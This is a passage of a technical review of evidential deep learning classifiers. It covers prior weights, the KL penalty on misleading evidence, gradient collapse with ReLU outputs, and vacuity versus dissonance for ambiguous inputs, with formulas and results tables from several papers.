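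Most evidential classifiers nonetheless use equal base rates. Liu and colleagues mention one exception, MERIT, which stages liver fibrosis and takes its base rates from how often each label occurs in the data. This seems sensible when some classes are rare, but it makes expected probability less safe as a signal for abstaining. If 90% of patients are healthy and the network finds no evidence in a scan, the expected probability of "healthy" is 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 on that probability would let the classifier answer, even though vacuity would still be 1.

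Two aims conflict in the choice of $W$. The first is that no evidence should mean a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which with equal base rates requires $W = K$. If $W$ is 2 and there are three classes, each parameter is 0.67 before any evidence is added, and the density is highest at the edges of the triangle, where at least one class has a probability near zero. The second aim is that a reasonable amount of evidence for one class should give it a high expected probability. With 100 classes and $W = 100$, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others gives that class an expected probability of only $101/200$, about one half, which Jøsang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both call counter-intuitive. With $W = 2$, the same evidence gives 0.98.

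Jøsang and colleagues meet both aims by letting the prior weight shrink as evidence arrives:

$$W = \frac{K + 2KE}{1 + KE}$$

This equals $K$ when there is no evidence and falls quickly towards 2 as evidence grows. With 100 classes, a total evidence of 1 already brings $W$ down to about 3 and vacuity to 0.75, whereas a fixed weight of 100 would leave vacuity at 0.99. Liu and colleagues use this formula in their version of the method. Chen and colleagues instead keep $W$ constant and tune it on held-out data. They chose 1 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, whereas the original rule would set $W$ to 10 for both, the number of classes. Their classifier labelled 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 88.5% for the original method, but they had also simplified the loss, so the gain cannot be credited to $W$ alone.

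The prior weight matters less for abstaining by vacuity than this debate suggests. Once a network is trained, $W/(E + W)$ falls as total evidence rises for any constant $W$, so changing $W$ changes the vacuity values but not how they rank the inputs. The 100-class objection is also weaker for a network than for a person counting observations, because a network can learn to produce evidence on any scale. To reach an expected probability of 0.99 with 100 classes, it needs evidence of 9,800 if $W$ is 100 and 196 if $W$ is 2. With the exponential activation, these correspond to logits of 9.2 and 5.3. The prior weight does change the expected probabilities, and therefore the loss, so it mainly affects how much evidence the network learns to produce.

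## How the training loss teaches a network to withhold evidence

The formulas for vacuity and expected probability accept any non-negative numbers, so even an untrained network produces a vacuity for every input, but that value is meaningless before training. Training has to make the evidence large for inputs the network can classify reliably and small for the rest. Sensoy and colleagues used a loss with one part that fits the labels and another that penalises misleading evidence, which is evidence for any class other than the labelled one.

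### The expected squared error

Write the correct label as a list $y$, with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. For a network that returns a single list of probabilities $p$, a natural loss is the squared error $\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2$. An evidential network returns a Dirichlet distribution over such lists, so the 2018 loss averages the squared error over that distribution. With $\mathbb{E}$ for this average,

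$$L_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[(y_k - p_k)^2\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( y_k^2 - 2y_k\,\mathbb{E}[p_k] + \mathbb{E}[p_k^2] \Big)$$

The average of $p_k$ is the expected probability $\hat p_k$, and the average of $p_k^2$ is $\hat p_k^2$ plus the variance of $p_k$. Substituting both gives

$$L_{\text{fit}} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - \hat p_k)^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}}_{\text{variance}}$$

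The error term approaches zero as the expected probability of the labelled class approaches one. The variance term shrinks as the strength $S$ grows, so more evidence of any kind reduces it if the expected probabilities stay fixed.

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about this loss. The first is that each class's variance term is always smaller than its error term, which they take to mean that fitting the label has priority over narrowing the distribution. The second is that adding evidence for the labelled class always lowers the error term, because it raises the expected probability of that class and lowers all the others.

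The third proposition is that removing some evidence from the wrong class with the most evidence also lowers the error term. Removing evidence from a different wrong class can raise it. For example, with parameters (1, 2, 10) and the first class correct, the error term is 1.47. Removing the single unit of evidence for the second class raises it to 1.54, because most of the freed probability goes to the third class, which is also wrong.

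These statements apply to a single labelled input whose evidence can change freely. In a real network, the same weights produce the evidence for every input, so changing them to reduce the loss on one input may increase it on another.

Sensoy and colleagues considered two other ways to fit the labels, both based on logarithms:

$$-\log \hat p_y = \log S - \log \alpha_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[-\log p_y] = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$$

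The left-hand loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the expected probability of the labelled class. The right-hand loss averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log \Gamma$. The 2018 paper rejects both because, in its experiments, they produced excessively high beliefs and were less stable than the squared error. It leaves the theoretical explanation to future work.

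A small calculation may partly explain why the averaged cross-entropy did badly. With three classes and the first correct, its loss is 1.50 for no evidence and 1.45 for parameters of (2, 4, 1), which favour a wrong class, so the wrong answer gets a lower loss than no answer. The squared error reverses the order, with 0.83 for no evidence and 0.93 for the wrong answer. But cross-entropy on the expected probability also reverses it, with 1.10 and 1.25, so the calculation does not explain why that loss did badly too.

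### A penalty for misleading evidence

The squared error is not always lower for ignorance than for a wrong answer. When the first class is correct, parameters of (2, 3, 1) favour the second class but give a loss of 0.81, slightly less than the loss for no evidence at all.

Shared weights add to the problem. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a digit network learns that a large circle is evidence for a zero. Some sixes also contain a large circle, and the network should produce less evidence for zero on those images. But if such sixes are rare, weakening the response to circles raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps producing the misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues accepted this as long as the network still classified the six correctly. If it could not, they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero.

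To bring this about, they first delete the evidence for the labelled class, by setting its Dirichlet parameter to 1. The remaining parameters $\tilde\alpha$ describe only the misleading evidence. They then measure how far this reduced Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two densities $q$ and $r$ this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \int q(p) \log \frac{q(p)}{r(p)}\, dp$$

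which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\tilde\alpha$, whose sum is $\tilde S$, the divergence from the uniform Dirichlet has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde S)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_k \Gamma(\tilde\alpha_k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\tilde\alpha_k - 1)\big[\psi(\tilde\alpha_k) - \psi(\tilde S)\big]$$

The full loss for one input is $L_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation weight.

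For the earlier parameters (2, 4, 1), with the first class correct and $\lambda = 1$, the expected probabilities are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. The error term is therefore $(25 + 16 + 1)/49 = 0.857$, and the variance term is 0.071. Removing the evidence for the correct class leaves (1, 4, 1). The first part of the KL formula is $\log 10 = 2.303$ and the second is $-3\,(1/4 + 1/5) = -1.35$, so the penalty is 0.953. The table compares this output with four others.

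| Parameters | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 1) | 0.857 | 0.071 | 0.953 | 1.88 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0.722 | 0.087 | 0.625 | 1.43 |
| (1, 1, 1), no evidence | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (41, 1, 1) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.01 |

With the penalty, the loss is lower when the network produces no evidence than when it gives either wrong answer. One unit of evidence for the right class lowers the loss further, and 40 units bring it close to zero. Training therefore pushes the network towards "I do not know" only as long as it cannot find evidence for the right class.

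Because the penalty does not depend on the labelled class's value, it is the same for (2, 3, 1) as for (100, 3, 1), although the second output is a confident correct answer. It therefore acts on every training input with misleading evidence, not only on those the network gets wrong.

The weight $\lambda$ rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then stays at 1. Sensoy and colleagues introduced this gradual rise because, early in training, a network misclassifies many inputs that it will later get right. A full penalty could push the evidence for those inputs to zero before the network has found useful features. In tests by Chen and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the original method classified 88.5% of the test images correctly with the gradual rise and 75.0% with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 from the start.

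Hayta and colleagues treat the KL term as an ordinary, optional penalty on wrong-class evidence. They point out that it can still change the scale of the evidence, and therefore both the vacuity and the expected probabilities.

The penalty may also change what low evidence means. The network learns to withhold evidence using only labelled training inputs, and the pressure to do so is greatest on those it tends to get wrong. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suggest that the KL term therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They found that the strength of the Dirichlet distribution sometimes differed enough between classes to tell them apart, especially in language models, and attribute this to a bias from misclassification. Low evidence of this kind could help a user catch errors on ordinary digits, but it might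 not help them spot the letter K.

### Inputs that stop teaching the network

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight in the network. If the gradient for an input is zero, its label has no effect on the weights. The loss reaches the weights through the logits, and for the logit $z_k$ the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} \cdot \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k}$$

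The last factor is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, it is 1 if the logit is positive and 0 otherwise. For softplus, it is $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, and for the exponential, it is $e^{z_k}$, which is the evidence itself. All three slopes go to zero as the evidence does, and the other factor does not grow to compensate.

Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, prove that if the network outputs zero evidence for a training input, the gradient of the loss on that input is zero. The proof covers the squared error and both logarithmic losses. The gradient is exactly zero with ReLU, but with softplus and the exponential it shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

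The gradient can shrink a great deal. Suppose there are three classes and all three logits are −5. In a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient for the correct logit is −0.67, the same as if all the logits were 0 or 100. With the exponential activation and the 2018 squared-error loss, it is about −0.003, or about 200 times smaller.

Training can itself drive a ReLU network to zero evidence for every class on an input. If the correct class has a negative logit and a wrong class has a positive one, the correct class gets no gradient, so the input can only help lower the evidence for the wrong class. Once that evidence also reaches zero, the network stops learning from the input. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it leaves out the labelled class, and it speeds up the loss of the remaining evidence. Other inputs still change the shared weights and may happen to make the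 correct logit positive.

ReLU units inside ordinary networks have a similar problem, which researchers often solve with variants that let some negative values through. Pandey and Yu note that those variants don't help here because they would allow negative evidence.

In one simple experiment, the entire training set was four handwritten digits. A small network with ReLU outputs, the squared error and no KL penalty soon classified two of them correctly. Its evidence for the other two fell to zero and was still zero after 100 training steps. The same network with softmax learned all four within a few steps.

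The effect is much more serious with many classes. Pandey and Yu trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, so random guessing is right 1% of the time. A softmax classifier reached 75.7% accuracy. The table shows the test accuracy of several evidential versions for three final values of $\lambda$, each reached after the usual ten-epoch rise. The last two rows include Pandey and Yu's correction, which is designed to restore the missing gradient.

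| Loss and activation | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, ReLU | 35.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Squared error, exponential | 75.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $-\log \hat p_y$, ReLU | 56.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| $-\log \hat p_y$, softplus | 73.9% | 75.7% | 37.6% |
| $-\log \hat p_y$, exponential | 76.3% | 72.7% | 2.6% |
| Squared error, exponential, corrected | 75.6% | 74.0% | 66.6% |
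| $-\log \hat p_y$, exponential, corrected | 76.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% |

The first row with $\lambda = 1$ is the 2018 method, which does no better than guessing on this task. The same combination reached 97.4% accuracy on MNIST digits, against 99.2% for softmax, so the original experiments on digits barely showed the problem.

Pandey and Yu also trained networks with $-\log \hat p_y$ and $\lambda = 1$ and counted the training images with a vacuity of at least 0.99, which means that the network gave almost no evidence and in effect answered "I do not know". This happened for all 50,000 images with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential, and 29,483 with softplus.

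The results are evidence against the squared error, the loss preferred in 2018. Pandey and Yu say it performs poorly because it can never exceed 2, however wrong the answer, so a strong penalty easily outweighs it. With three classes, 1,000 units of evidence for a single wrong class produce a KL penalty of 11.1. Removing misleading evidence then reduces the total loss most, even if the network also loses its ability to classify.

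They also argue that the exponential is the best activation, because its slope is steeper than that of softplus at any negative logit. This fits the results without a penalty but not those with a strong one, where softplus held up far better, so the slope near zero evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

### Restoring the missing gradient

The correction adds a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the labelled class when there is little evidence overall:

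$$L_{\text{cor}} = -u \log e_y$$

Here $u$ is the vacuity, which training treats as a constant when computing the gradient. With the exponential activation, $\log e_y$ is the logit $z_y$, so the gradient of this term with respect to $z_y$ is $-u$. For the input with three logits of −5, vacuity is 0.99, and the term changes the gradient on the correct logit from −0.003 to about −1. As evidence increases, vacuity falls and the correction shrinks.

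With the correction and $\lambda = 1$, only 30 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a vacuity of 0.99 or more. Accuracy was still 7 to 9 percentage points below softmax's, so the correction repairs most but not all of the damage from a strong penalty.

This correction term partly conflicts with the aim of the original loss. Sensoy and colleagues wanted evidence to shrink to zero on inputs the network could not classify, but the correction raises it on those inputs. It also raises evidence for the given label when that label is wrong. But failing to learn from the hardest training examples does not teach a network to withhold evidence on new inputs, which is what users need. In the one direct check that Pandey and Yu report, the correction did little harm. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, average vacuity on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from training, was 0.77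 without the correction and 0.76 with it. On familiar images, the averages were 0.32 and 0.27.

In December 2025, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* extended the correction to other activations. The new version works on the logit directly:

$$L_{\text{cor}} = \begin{cases} -u\,z_y & \text{if } z_y < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logit still has a value when the evidence is zero, so this formula avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It has no effect once the correct logit is positive. The paper also proposes a new activation, equal to $e^{z}$ for negative logits and $z + 1$ for positive ones. This keeps the steeper slope of the exponential at low evidence without its rapid growth at high evidence.

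The gains are small when the penalty weight is well chosen. On CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus and from 75.8% to 76.0% with the exponential. Accuracy varies by about as much between training runs. The new activation reached 75.9%, no better than the old ones.

The correction helps much more when labelled data is scarce. In one test, the researchers adapted a large pretrained image network to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with only five labelled images per class and $\lambda = 1$. With the exponential activation, the correction raised accuracy from 49.1% to 77.0%. With one image per class, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 46.5%. In the five-image setting, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 images from house numbers also rose from 0.633 to 0.882. The score was one minus the largest expected probability, so this result does not show that vacuity improved.

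The same paper shows that calibration error alone can be a misleading measure of success. With the full CIFAR-100 training set and $\lambda = 1$, an uncorrected network had an accuracy of 34.3% and gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many test images. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 1.6 percentage points because both its confidence and its accuracy were low. The corrected network was right about 70% of the time but had a calibration error of 26.4 points because it was far less confident than its accuracy justified. The paper leaves this underconfidence as an open problem.

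Setting $\lambda$ to zero would avoid the collapse, but the paper argues that some penalty is necessary. Its example is a network that restores damaged photographs of faces by repeatedly choosing among 1,024 classes. Without the penalty, the network's vacuity stayed between 0.0015 and 0.005, so every choice, right or wrong, had a total evidence of at least 200,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$, choices with lower vacuity were more often correct.

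### What the loss can do without

Chen and colleagues simplified the original method. Their first version, R-EDL, tunes the prior weight and drops the variance term from the loss. Its successor, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty, leaving only the squared error of the expected probabilities, $\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2$.

The variance term always rewards more evidence, which shrinks the Dirichlet distribution towards a single point, where it no longer expresses any uncertainty. Some critics object to the term for this reason, but dropping it would not remove the incentive. The error term also rewards more evidence, because the expected probability of the correct class approaches 1 only as the evidence for that class grows without limit.

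The table shows how changing the three settings, separately and together, affected results on CIFAR-10. The detection column measures how well vacuity separated ordinary test images from six collections of unfamiliar ones. It gives the average area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of ranking for which 100 is perfect.

| Prior weight | Variance term | KL penalty | Accuracy | Detection |
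|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | kept | kept | 88.5% | 82.3 |
| 8 | kept | kept | 89.3% | 83.8 |
| 10 | dropped | kept | 88.3% | 82.4 |
| 10 | kept | dropped | 90.2% | 84.5 |
| 8 (R-EDL) | dropped | kept | 90.1% | 83.7 |
| 8 | kept | dropped | 90.3% | 84.5 |
| 10 | dropped | dropped | 90.2% | 85.1 |
| 8 (Re-EDL) | dropped | dropped | 90.1% | 85.5 |

Dropping the KL penalty had the largest effect of any single change, while dropping only the variance term had almost none. The detection scores typically varied by one or two points between training runs, so the order of the last few rows is uncertain. The settings made little difference to finding the classifier's own mistakes on ordinary images, where all eight versions scored between 98.7 and 99.0 on the same kind of scale.

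The penalty had a much larger effect on the amount of evidence. With the original loss, total evidence averaged 285 on ordinary test images and 29 on unfamiliar ones. Removing the penalty raised these averages to 1,172 and 471. In a ten-class problem, 29 units of evidence mean a vacuity of 0.26, and 471 mean 0.02. Without the penalty, vacuity ranks the images slightly better, but a user who takes the number literally would conclude that the network almost never lacks evidence. This helps reconcile the two papers, since Chen and colleagues judge vacuity by how it ranks inputs, while the December 2025 paper also criticizes its narrow range of values.

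The penalty removes nearly all the misleading evidence, which also explains why vacuity and the largest expected probability were interchangeable in the original method. In Re-EDL, more misleading evidence remains, and the two measures give different results. Vacuity scored 89.9 at detecting house numbers, against 87.8 for the largest expected probability, and was ahead or level on the other five collections.

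Chen and colleagues regard the formula for expected probability as essential. With the same squared-error loss, replacing softmax with this formula raised the detection score from 81.3 to 85.5. The formula differs from softmax in two ways: it replaces the exponential with softplus, and it adds a constant to each class before dividing by the total. Softplus alone scored 83.5, and the constant alone scored 82.4. With cross-entropy, the full formula produced a similar gain, from 80.3 to 84.6. These results suggest that much of the method's benefit comes from its output formula and remains without the part of the loss meant to teach ignorance.

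The penalty did help in some of their tests. When they added moderate random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL classified 45.7% of them correctly and Re-EDL 44.2%. R-EDL was also better at telling noisy images from clean ones, scoring 83.0 against 80.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces overfitting here, as other common methods do, by keeping the network's outputs small.

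One objection to the penalty is that it can count reasonable evidence as misleading. A badly written 3 can look like an 8, so a network might reasonably assign some evidence to both. The penalty still trains the network to remove the evidence for 8, even if it already classifies the image correctly as a 3.

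## Ambiguous inputs: little evidence or conflicting evidence

Researchers disagree about what an evidential classifier should output for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero whenever the network cannot classify an example correctly, which would put vacuity close to 1. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, wanted ample evidence for both digits, and therefore low vacuity.

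If the network produces little evidence for a figure that could be a 4 or a 9, a threshold on vacuity is enough to make it abstain, but the user cannot tell that figure from a non-digit such as the letter K. If it produces plenty of evidence for both digits, it can report "4 or 9", but the user needs a second score that detects conflict to make it abstain.

### Dissonance

Subjective logic supplies such a score, dissonance. It starts from the balance between the beliefs in two classes,

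$$\mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_j) = 1 - \frac{|b_i - b_j|}{b_i + b_j}$$

which is 1 if the beliefs are equal and falls towards 0 as one outweighs the other. It counts as 0 if either belief is zero. Dissonance multiplies the belief in each class by its average balance with the other classes, giving more weight to rivals with more belief, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\, \mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}$$

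The table applies the formula to a ten-class digit network.

| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Largest expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 for 4, 1 for 9 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 45 for 4, 45 for 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 60 for 4, 30 for 9 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 90 for 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.91 |

Balance never exceeds 1, so dissonance cannot exceed the sum of the beliefs, which is $1 - u$. Vacuity and dissonance therefore cannot both be close to 1. One unit of evidence for each digit is a perfectly balanced conflict, but its dissonance is low because there is so little evidence.

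Trained networks can produce high dissonance. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a cat for which an evidential classifier had a belief of 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog". Dissonance was 0.70 and vacuity only 0.28, so a user who looked at vacuity alone would have had little warning that the classifier barely favoured "dog" over "cat". On MNIST digits, however, many images had almost no dissonance, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the dataset. They added harder photographs to have enough conflict to study. Their penalty on misleading evidence may also have contributed to the low dissonance on MNIST.

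High dissonance does not prove that the label is ambiguous. Another photograph shows a parachutist and the Statue of Liberty, and the classifier had no class for statues. It assigned a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", with a dissonance of 0.65. The conflict came from two separate objects, the parachutist and the statue, which is shaped a little like a church tower.

Hu and colleagues tested vacuity and dissonance together on artificial data, points on a plane from three overlapping clusters. Dissonance was high along the boundaries between the clusters. Vacuity was low wherever there were training points, including the boundaries, and high further out. The entropy of the expected probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, was high in both places, so it could not distinguish them. Hu and colleagues had trained the classifier to produce this pattern, using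 a loss that rewarded high vacuity on artificially generated points outside the clusters and did not penalize misleading evidence.

Hu and colleagues trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unfamiliar inputs. The original method assigned about as much entropy to familiar photographs it misclassified as to unfamiliar ones. With their training method, even the misclassified familiar photographs had very low vacuity.

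### What the original loss rewards

We can work out whether the 2018 loss is lower with little evidence or with conflicting evidence in a simple case. Suppose there are only two classes, 4 and 9, and the training data contains many digits that the network cannot tell apart, half of them labelled 4 and half 9. By symmetry, the best output has the same Dirichlet parameter $a$ for both classes.

Both expected probabilities are then 1/2, so the error term is 0.5 whichever label an example has. The variance term is $0.5/(2a+1)$. The penalty ignores the labelled class, so it applies to the parameters $(1, a)$, for which the KL formula reduces to $\ln a - 1 + 1/a$. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected loss is

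$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{2a+1} + \ln a - 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

More evidence lowers the variance term but raises the penalty. The loss is lowest near $a = 1.12$, where total evidence is 0.24, vacuity is about 0.89 and dissonance is only 0.11. A million more examples with the same split of labels would not change this, because the average loss would be the same. In a ten-class network with evidence only for 4 and 9, the loss is lowest when total evidence is about 0.25, and vacuity is then 0.98.

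So at full strength the penalty produces what Sensoy and colleagues wanted, but a weaker penalty does not. For any regularisation weight, the best $a$ in the two-class case satisfies

$$\lambda\,(a-1)(2a+1)^2 = a^2$$

and vacuity is $1/a$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ vacuity is 0.36, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 0.04. Without a penalty there is no best value, and more evidence for both classes always lowers the loss. The same loss can therefore teach a network to report ignorance or conflict about the same figure, depending on a number that the user chooses before training.

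The result also depends on how the labels split. If 90% of the figures are labelled 4 and 10% are labelled 9, then with $\lambda = 1$ the best output has about 4.4 units of evidence for 4 and none for 9. Vacuity is about 0.31, and dissonance is zero even though one label in ten disagrees. If all the labels agree, evidence for the shared label is not penalised, so the best amount is unlimited and vacuity approaches zero.

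In this calculation, vacuity measures how mixed the labels are, which is aleatoric uncertainty, but Sensoy and colleagues presented the same quantity as epistemic uncertainty.

Real networks may not reach these values. The calculation assumes that the network cannot tell the figures apart, but a large network may memorise the label of each training image, which would leave little conflict during training. Its evidence for a new ambiguous figure would then depend on which training images the figure resembles. This may explain why the photograph of the cat received substantial evidence for both "cat" and "dog" despite the penalty.

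### A loss that fixes the total

Other evidential losses treat ambiguous inputs differently. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed a family of them. Several methods combine the averaged cross-entropy with a KL penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution, including the labelled class:

$$L = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_y] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(p \mid \alpha) \,\|\, D(p \mid 1, \dots, 1)\big)$$

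Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability that an input has label $k$, and let $\nu = 1/\lambda$. Averaging the loss over the possible labels replaces $-\log p_y$ with $-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k$. Now consider a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + \nu\eta_k$. The logarithm of its density is $\nu \sum_k \eta_k \log p_k$ plus a constant, which is the same sum multiplied by $-\nu$. We can therefore combine the two parts of the average loss into one:

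$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(p \mid \alpha) \,\|\, D(p \mid 1 + \nu\eta)\big) + \text{constant}$$

This is lowest when the two distributions are the same, so the best output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\eta_k, \qquad e_k = \nu\eta_k, \qquad E = \nu$$

Each class receives evidence in proportion to its true label probability. The total is always $\nu$, whether the digit is clear or ambiguous and however many training examples there were. The table compares this with the 2018 loss for two classes and $\lambda = 1$.

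| Labels of identical figures | 2018 loss: best evidence | Vacuity | Cross-entropy with full penalty: best evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | No limit for 4, none for 9 | Approaches 0 | (1, 0) | 0.67 |
| 90% 4, 10% 9 | (4.4, 0) | 0.31 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.67 |
| 50% 4, 50% 9 | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.89 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the fixed total is 100. The best evidence is then (100, 0) for a clear 4 and (50, 50) for an evenly ambiguous figure. Vacuity is 0.02 for both, while dissonance is 0 for the clear figure and 0.98 for the ambiguous one. The ambiguous figure therefore gets the conflicting evidence that Hu and colleagues wanted. A threshold on dissonance or on the largest expected probability could make the classifier abstain on the ambiguous figure but not the clear one, whereas a threshold on vacuity could not, because vacuity is the same for both.

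Shen and colleagues also list the 2018 method in their family, but they write its penalty as if it covered the labelled class. The actual 2018 loss exempts that class, so the fixed total does not apply to it. That loss also uses the squared error, for which Shen and colleagues give no simple formula even with the full penalty. The exemption explains most of the contrast in the table. On a clear input, evidence for the right label is not penalized, but when labels are mixed, all evidence is misleading, and therefore penalized, part of the time.

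### Tests on ambiguous digits

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to reduce the penalty on evidence for a plausible second class. Their example is a photograph that contains both a dog and a cat but is labelled only "dog". The original loss treats even reasonable evidence for "cat" as an error.

I-EDL weights each class's part of the squared-error loss by $\psi'(\alpha_k)$, where $\psi'$ is the derivative of the digamma function. This weight comes from Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter. It is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and about 0.10 for a class with 10 units. So if the network finds a lot of evidence for "cat" when the label is "dog", the error for "cat" counts for less. Another term in the loss discourages excessive evidence overall.

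I-EDL raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.6% to 89.2%, and it was slightly better than the original method at ranking the network's correct answers above its mistakes. These tests do not show how it treats ambiguous images, because ordinary test sets do not mark which images are ambiguous. I-EDL also keeps the KL penalty on misleading evidence, so it removes only part of the training pressure against conflicting evidence.

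Yoon and Kim (2025) ran a more direct test in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to ordinary MNIST, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. With the original evidential method, the uncertainty scores of ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with those of clothing. Some clean digits also had high scores. The overlap is roughly what the two-class calculation predicts for the original loss, which rewards little evidence when labels are mixed.

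The table gives each method's accuracy on the digits, then two ranking scores, where 100 is perfect. The first score measures how well the method separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the second measures how well it separated digits from clothing.

| Method | Accuracy | Right and wrong answers | Digits and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.9% | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Original evidential method | 77.4% | 95.2 | 92.2 |
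| I-EDL | 83.5% | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Yoon and Kim's method, ordinary Dirichlet | 83.3% | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| Yoon and Kim's method, full version | 84.3% | 96.2 | 99.8 |

The original method did worse than plain softmax confidence on all three measures. Its accuracy also varied by almost six points between training runs, while the accuracy of the other methods in the table barely varied. The methods differ little in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, which matters most for abstaining on ambiguous digits. Even the full version of Yoon and Kim's method was only 0.2 points ahead of softmax.

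Yoon and Kim suspect that the Dirichlet distribution itself is to blame, because it is too restrictive to describe ambiguity. Their network predicts a mixture of $K$ Dirichlet distributions instead:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, D(p \mid \alpha + \tau \mathbf{1}_k)$$

Here $\alpha + \tau \mathbf{1}_k$ adds $\tau$ to the parameter for class $k$ only, and $q_k$ is the weight of that component. The network outputs $\alpha$, $\tau$ and the weights $q_k$. If $\tau$ is 1 and each $q_k$ equals $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of the parameters, the mixture is the ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

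Yoon and Kim tested that special case, shown in the fourth row of the table. It scored 97.9 at separating digits from clothing, so about three quarters of the improvement over the original method must have come from their other changes rather than from the more flexible distribution. They dropped the KL penalty, switched to the exponential activation, added a term to the loss, and limited how sharply the network's features can change with the input. The experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

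The flexible distribution does look different on individual images. For one digit labelled 9 that resembles a 7, the original method produced a single peak skewed towards one class. The flexible distribution had separate peaks for 7 and 9, which Yoon and Kim interpret as hesitation between two plausible answers.

Two peaks may not be the right output for an ambiguous digit. One peak near certainty for 7 and another near certainty for 9 describe a figure that has one clear answer, which the network has not yet learned. If half of all such figures are 7s and the other half are 9s, the true probability of each class is one half, and a well-informed network should have a single narrow peak there. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution can express this with large, equal amounts of evidence for both classes. The two-peaked output may still help a reader who wants to know which labels are plausible,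 but it represents a lack of knowledge more than randomness in the labels.

Yoon and Kim judge success by whether epistemic uncertainty rises from clean digits to ambiguous ones and again to clothing. But if the training set has plenty of ambiguous digits, more data would not settle their labels, so there is no obvious reason for ambiguous digits to have much higher epistemic uncertainty than clean ones.

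### Comparing uncertainty with human disagreement

Digits made to be ambiguous may not resemble the hard cases that people meet in practice. Another approach is to ask many people to label the same ordinary input and see whether a network's uncertainty rises when they disagree. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, 2026) applies this test to a relative of the evidential classifier that uses three output layers, called heads, instead of a Dirichlet distribution. Each head divides one unit of belief between the individual classes and the whole set of classes, and the network then combines the results.

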